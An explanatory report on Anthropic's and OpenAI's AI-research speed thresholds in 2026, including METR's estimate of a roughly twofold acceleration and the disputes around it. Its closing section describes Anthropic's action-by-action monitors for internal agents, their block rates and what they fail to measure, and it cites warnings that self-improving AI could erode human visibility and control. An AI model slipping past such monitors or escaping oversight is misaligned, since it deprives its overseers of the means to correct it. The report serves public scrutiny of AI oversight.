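An outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had obeyed such a rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date, and that the company alone decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Safety research is hard to separate from other work because a better method of making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful. An independent evaluator could check much of this by reading Anthropic's planned logs of all its AI development, which would show which models had run which experiments. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

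Others think a waiting period is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build AI safely. A ban would apply to a level of capability no matter how slowly a developer reached it, so a separate speed category would be largely unnecessary.

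## How Anthropic and OpenAI applied their speed thresholds in 2026

For most of the year, Anthropic judged that it was below its speed threshold, though with less and less certainty. It then told investors that it had met the threshold, and almost three weeks later it announced its 14-day wait.

### Anthropic's estimates before November

On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which covered AI that could fully automate entry-level research. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment had become more subjective than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Crossing the threshold would have required something similar, so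 Anthropic took on much of that obligation without having to decide whether a model had crossed it.

Two weeks later Anthropic's rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In a Risk Report the same month, the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its own staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own later tests suggested that the model could not do such research and nobody had reported it automating a whole field.

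METR also objected to the design of the category. It said Anthropic had argued as if the danger began with full automation, overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before then. A developer that tested only whether a model could replace its researchers would miss that speedup.

In its August Risk Report, which covered the models it had on 15 July, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would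 have been more informative than "less than two".

Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 comes to about 11 days of ordinary progress, which is too little to measure. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold, though METR considered a crossing plausible.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its models do. It reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from below 1 per cent in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing the work. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured, so the substitution condition still looked some way off. The system card for Opus 5.5, which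 reports Anthropic's safety tests of that model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

Anthropic then changed the prospectus for its stock market listing twice in two weeks. In the first version, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

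### METR's study

Anthropic had asked METR to look at its data earlier in the year, because it expected progress to keep accelerating. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They analysed test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It therefore relied heavily on scores that Anthropic supplied.

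METR's main evidence was an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, against time. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would favour the smaller estimate, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would favour the larger one.

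The shape of the line is also open to dispute. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a single jump followed by a steeper line fitted the scores quite well. The jump came when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus. In this fit, progress since the jump has run at 1.63 times the old pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. Whether progress jumped or accelerated matters for a speed threshold because a company benefits only once from moving to a larger model, while a steeper line keeps shortening the time available. However, dprkay left the Sonnet models out of the fit and had not seen the redacted data.

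| Estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic | Factor |
|---|---|
| System card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
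| dprkay, after a single jump | 1.63 |

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout, but steady growth produces steady progress, so only faster growth could have explained the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026.

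AI was contributing mainly as an assistant. METR understood that models could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the 12-fold productivity gain in staff polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their estimates and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

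METR listed reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at ordinary work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would become a bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view of this had changed several times during the study.

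Readers can check little of the argument because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table showing which important evidence from its full report of about 100 pages it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. The redactions therefore conceal judgements more than a decisive measurement, and someone with the full report might still reasonably disagree with METR.

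### Two different baselines

METR's doubling and the doubling in Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy uses two baselines, the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. METR's period overlaps the 2018 to 2024 baseline in the February version of the policy by only ten months.

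The difference could change the answer. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, as METR guesses, the pace without AI would have risen to about 1.2. The actual pace is about 1.6 times that, which falls short of a doubling. With the same 80 per cent share, Anthropic would need to move at about 2.7 times its old pace to reach twice the pace it would expect without AI, which is near the top of METR's range.

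This is a rough calculation that METR did not make. It may be too strict, because the old pace probably included some help from AI by 2025, and removing that help would lower the baseline and raise the factor. Using the fastest past pace, as required, would raise the baseline and lower the factor, because the fastest stretch of METR's 20 months must be above their average unless progress was perfectly even.

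Cotra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's report and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if progress before October 2025 fairly represents progress without AI, but judging whether it does depends mostly on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### A threshold met by expectation

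Anthropic issued the Mythos 5.2 system card on 9 November, four days after METR published its study. The company found that the model had not met the speed threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and judged that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

Anthropic declared the threshold met in the next day's amendment to the prospectus and said it was not relying on its observations of current models. It also deleted an earlier statement that it had designated none of those models as exceeding the threshold.

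The policy sensibly allows Anthropic to rely on an expectation, because benchmark scores reflect how fast research was moving when a company built the models it has just tested. A company that waits for a clear trend therefore learns of an acceleration months late, as Anthropic had admitted in its prospectus to doing. The problem is likely to grow, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post on public models from 20 November, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

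However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to challenge than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Recent forecasts of AI's effect on research have also not been very accurate. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Both forecasts were too low, which gives some support to a company that acts on expected acceleration before it has proof.

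The determination also calls for some caution because it appeared in a prospectus. A company that omits a known risk from a prospectus could face lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to disclose early. The company also has a commercial motive, since a doubling in the pace of research is attractive to investors as well as dangerous. It would hardly want to tell them that its model could help make a biological weapon. Neither motive shows that the determination was wrong.

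### Why the rate belongs to the company

Testing a single model cannot show how fast a company is progressing, because the rate also depends on how earlier models scored and when they appeared. Suppose a new model scores 170 on an index, and the best earlier model scored 155. The company is gaining 30 points a year if the earlier model appeared six months before, but only 15 if it appeared a year before. The new model's abilities are the same in both cases.

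A model affects the pace of progress through the research it helps with. Mythos 5.2 may have contributed to a doubling, but the evidence will be in the scores of models that Anthropic trains with its help. The system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, included an estimate that research had sped up 1.7 times, though Haiku itself is unlikely to have done much of that research. METR's estimate was higher, mainly because it also counted unreleased models. A reader who saw only the cards of released models would therefore have seen a lower estimate of the company's speed.

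Some rules in Anthropic's policy apply only to models labeled "highly capable", a label a model receives when it crosses the speed threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but its newest model has not, it is unclear which model, if any, the label now covers. Anthropic could apply it to every model it uses for research, but it seems to have left that question to the further reports promised in the November filing.

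### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made a claim about automating research but did not tie it to a pace of AI progress. On 6 September it announced that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal from the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, quotes OpenAI's definition of the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that could choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

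The intern is close to OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which describes a mid-career engineer as an assistant. An intern is less capable than that, so OpenAI could consistently claim to have the intern and say it has not reached High. But the quantity of work may make up for its quality. At 3.1 agent workdays for each human one, each researcher would have the equivalent of one such assistant on average if an agent's workday were worth about a third of a strong engineer's.

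Use varied widely around the average. Kahn reports that the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents in mid-August, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's threshold refers to the overall equivalent of every researcher having such an assistant, so a few researchers with dozens of capable agents could meet it for the rest, even if these figures suggest that not every researcher has one yet.

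None of this is a self-improvement rating, so it does not settle whether any OpenAI model has reached High in that category. The research intern was a target OpenAI set for itself, not a level in the Preparedness Framework, and the Critical ratings it announced in September and November were for cybersecurity. A High rating would in any case oblige OpenAI to do little more, because Astra's cybersecurity rating already requires the same security controls.

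The available evidence suggests that the pace of progress is well below OpenAI's Critical threshold, a fivefold pace that lasts several months. The top of METR's range for Anthropic is only 3 times the earlier rate, although METR did not study OpenAI. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests exaggerate progress on real work. He uses internal OpenAI data on the length of task that its models complete 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than implied by extrapolations from METR's tests or by the *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress.

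Naam's evidence supports METR's caution about well-specified tasks, but it does not refute the 1.9 figure for Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. Growth that falls short of an ambitious forecast may also still be faster than a company's earlier pace. OpenAI concedes in its September post that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", the problem that its threshold anticipates.

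### What followed, and what the announcements left out

After declaring the threshold met, Anthropic told investors it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

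The 14-day wait and the delayed training run came on 30 November. Neither is among the measures that Anthropic's policy attaches to the speed threshold, so they are weak evidence that crossing it makes the company slow down. Amodei had also been calling for a slower pace since September, two months before the determination.

Anthropic warns in the filing that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people may then struggle to understand and control. OpenAI describes much the same loss of oversight in its self-improvement entry. In the passages that Zinner quotes from the filing and the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic does not estimate how many people such a loss could harm or what it could cost, and it does not state how much acceleration, or how much resulting risk, it would accept.

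METR came closest to a statement about risk when it called the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but it gave no number for that risk and no limit to compare it with. METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, so it did not treat a doubling as a catastrophe.

Anthropic published some evidence about its safeguards in September, before the determination. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents worked at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitoring system checked each action before the agent could take it. Research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, and the company passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

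These figures measure the monitors' workload but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed, which Anthropic would need to know to test whether the monitoring is sufficient. It would also have to repeat the test as the number of agents grew, because a small team can handle 50 cases a week but not several thousand.

Anthropic also reported how much of the computing power for its AI research went to safety, which bears on whether safety work is keeping up. In one week in July, the share was about 6 per cent overall and about 12 per cent for research that AI itself was driving, which suggests that AI was automating safety research as well as work on making models more capable. Anthropic called both figures conservative. However, they don't measure how fast safety work is progressing, and the company notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise, which its agents cannot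 supply in the same way.
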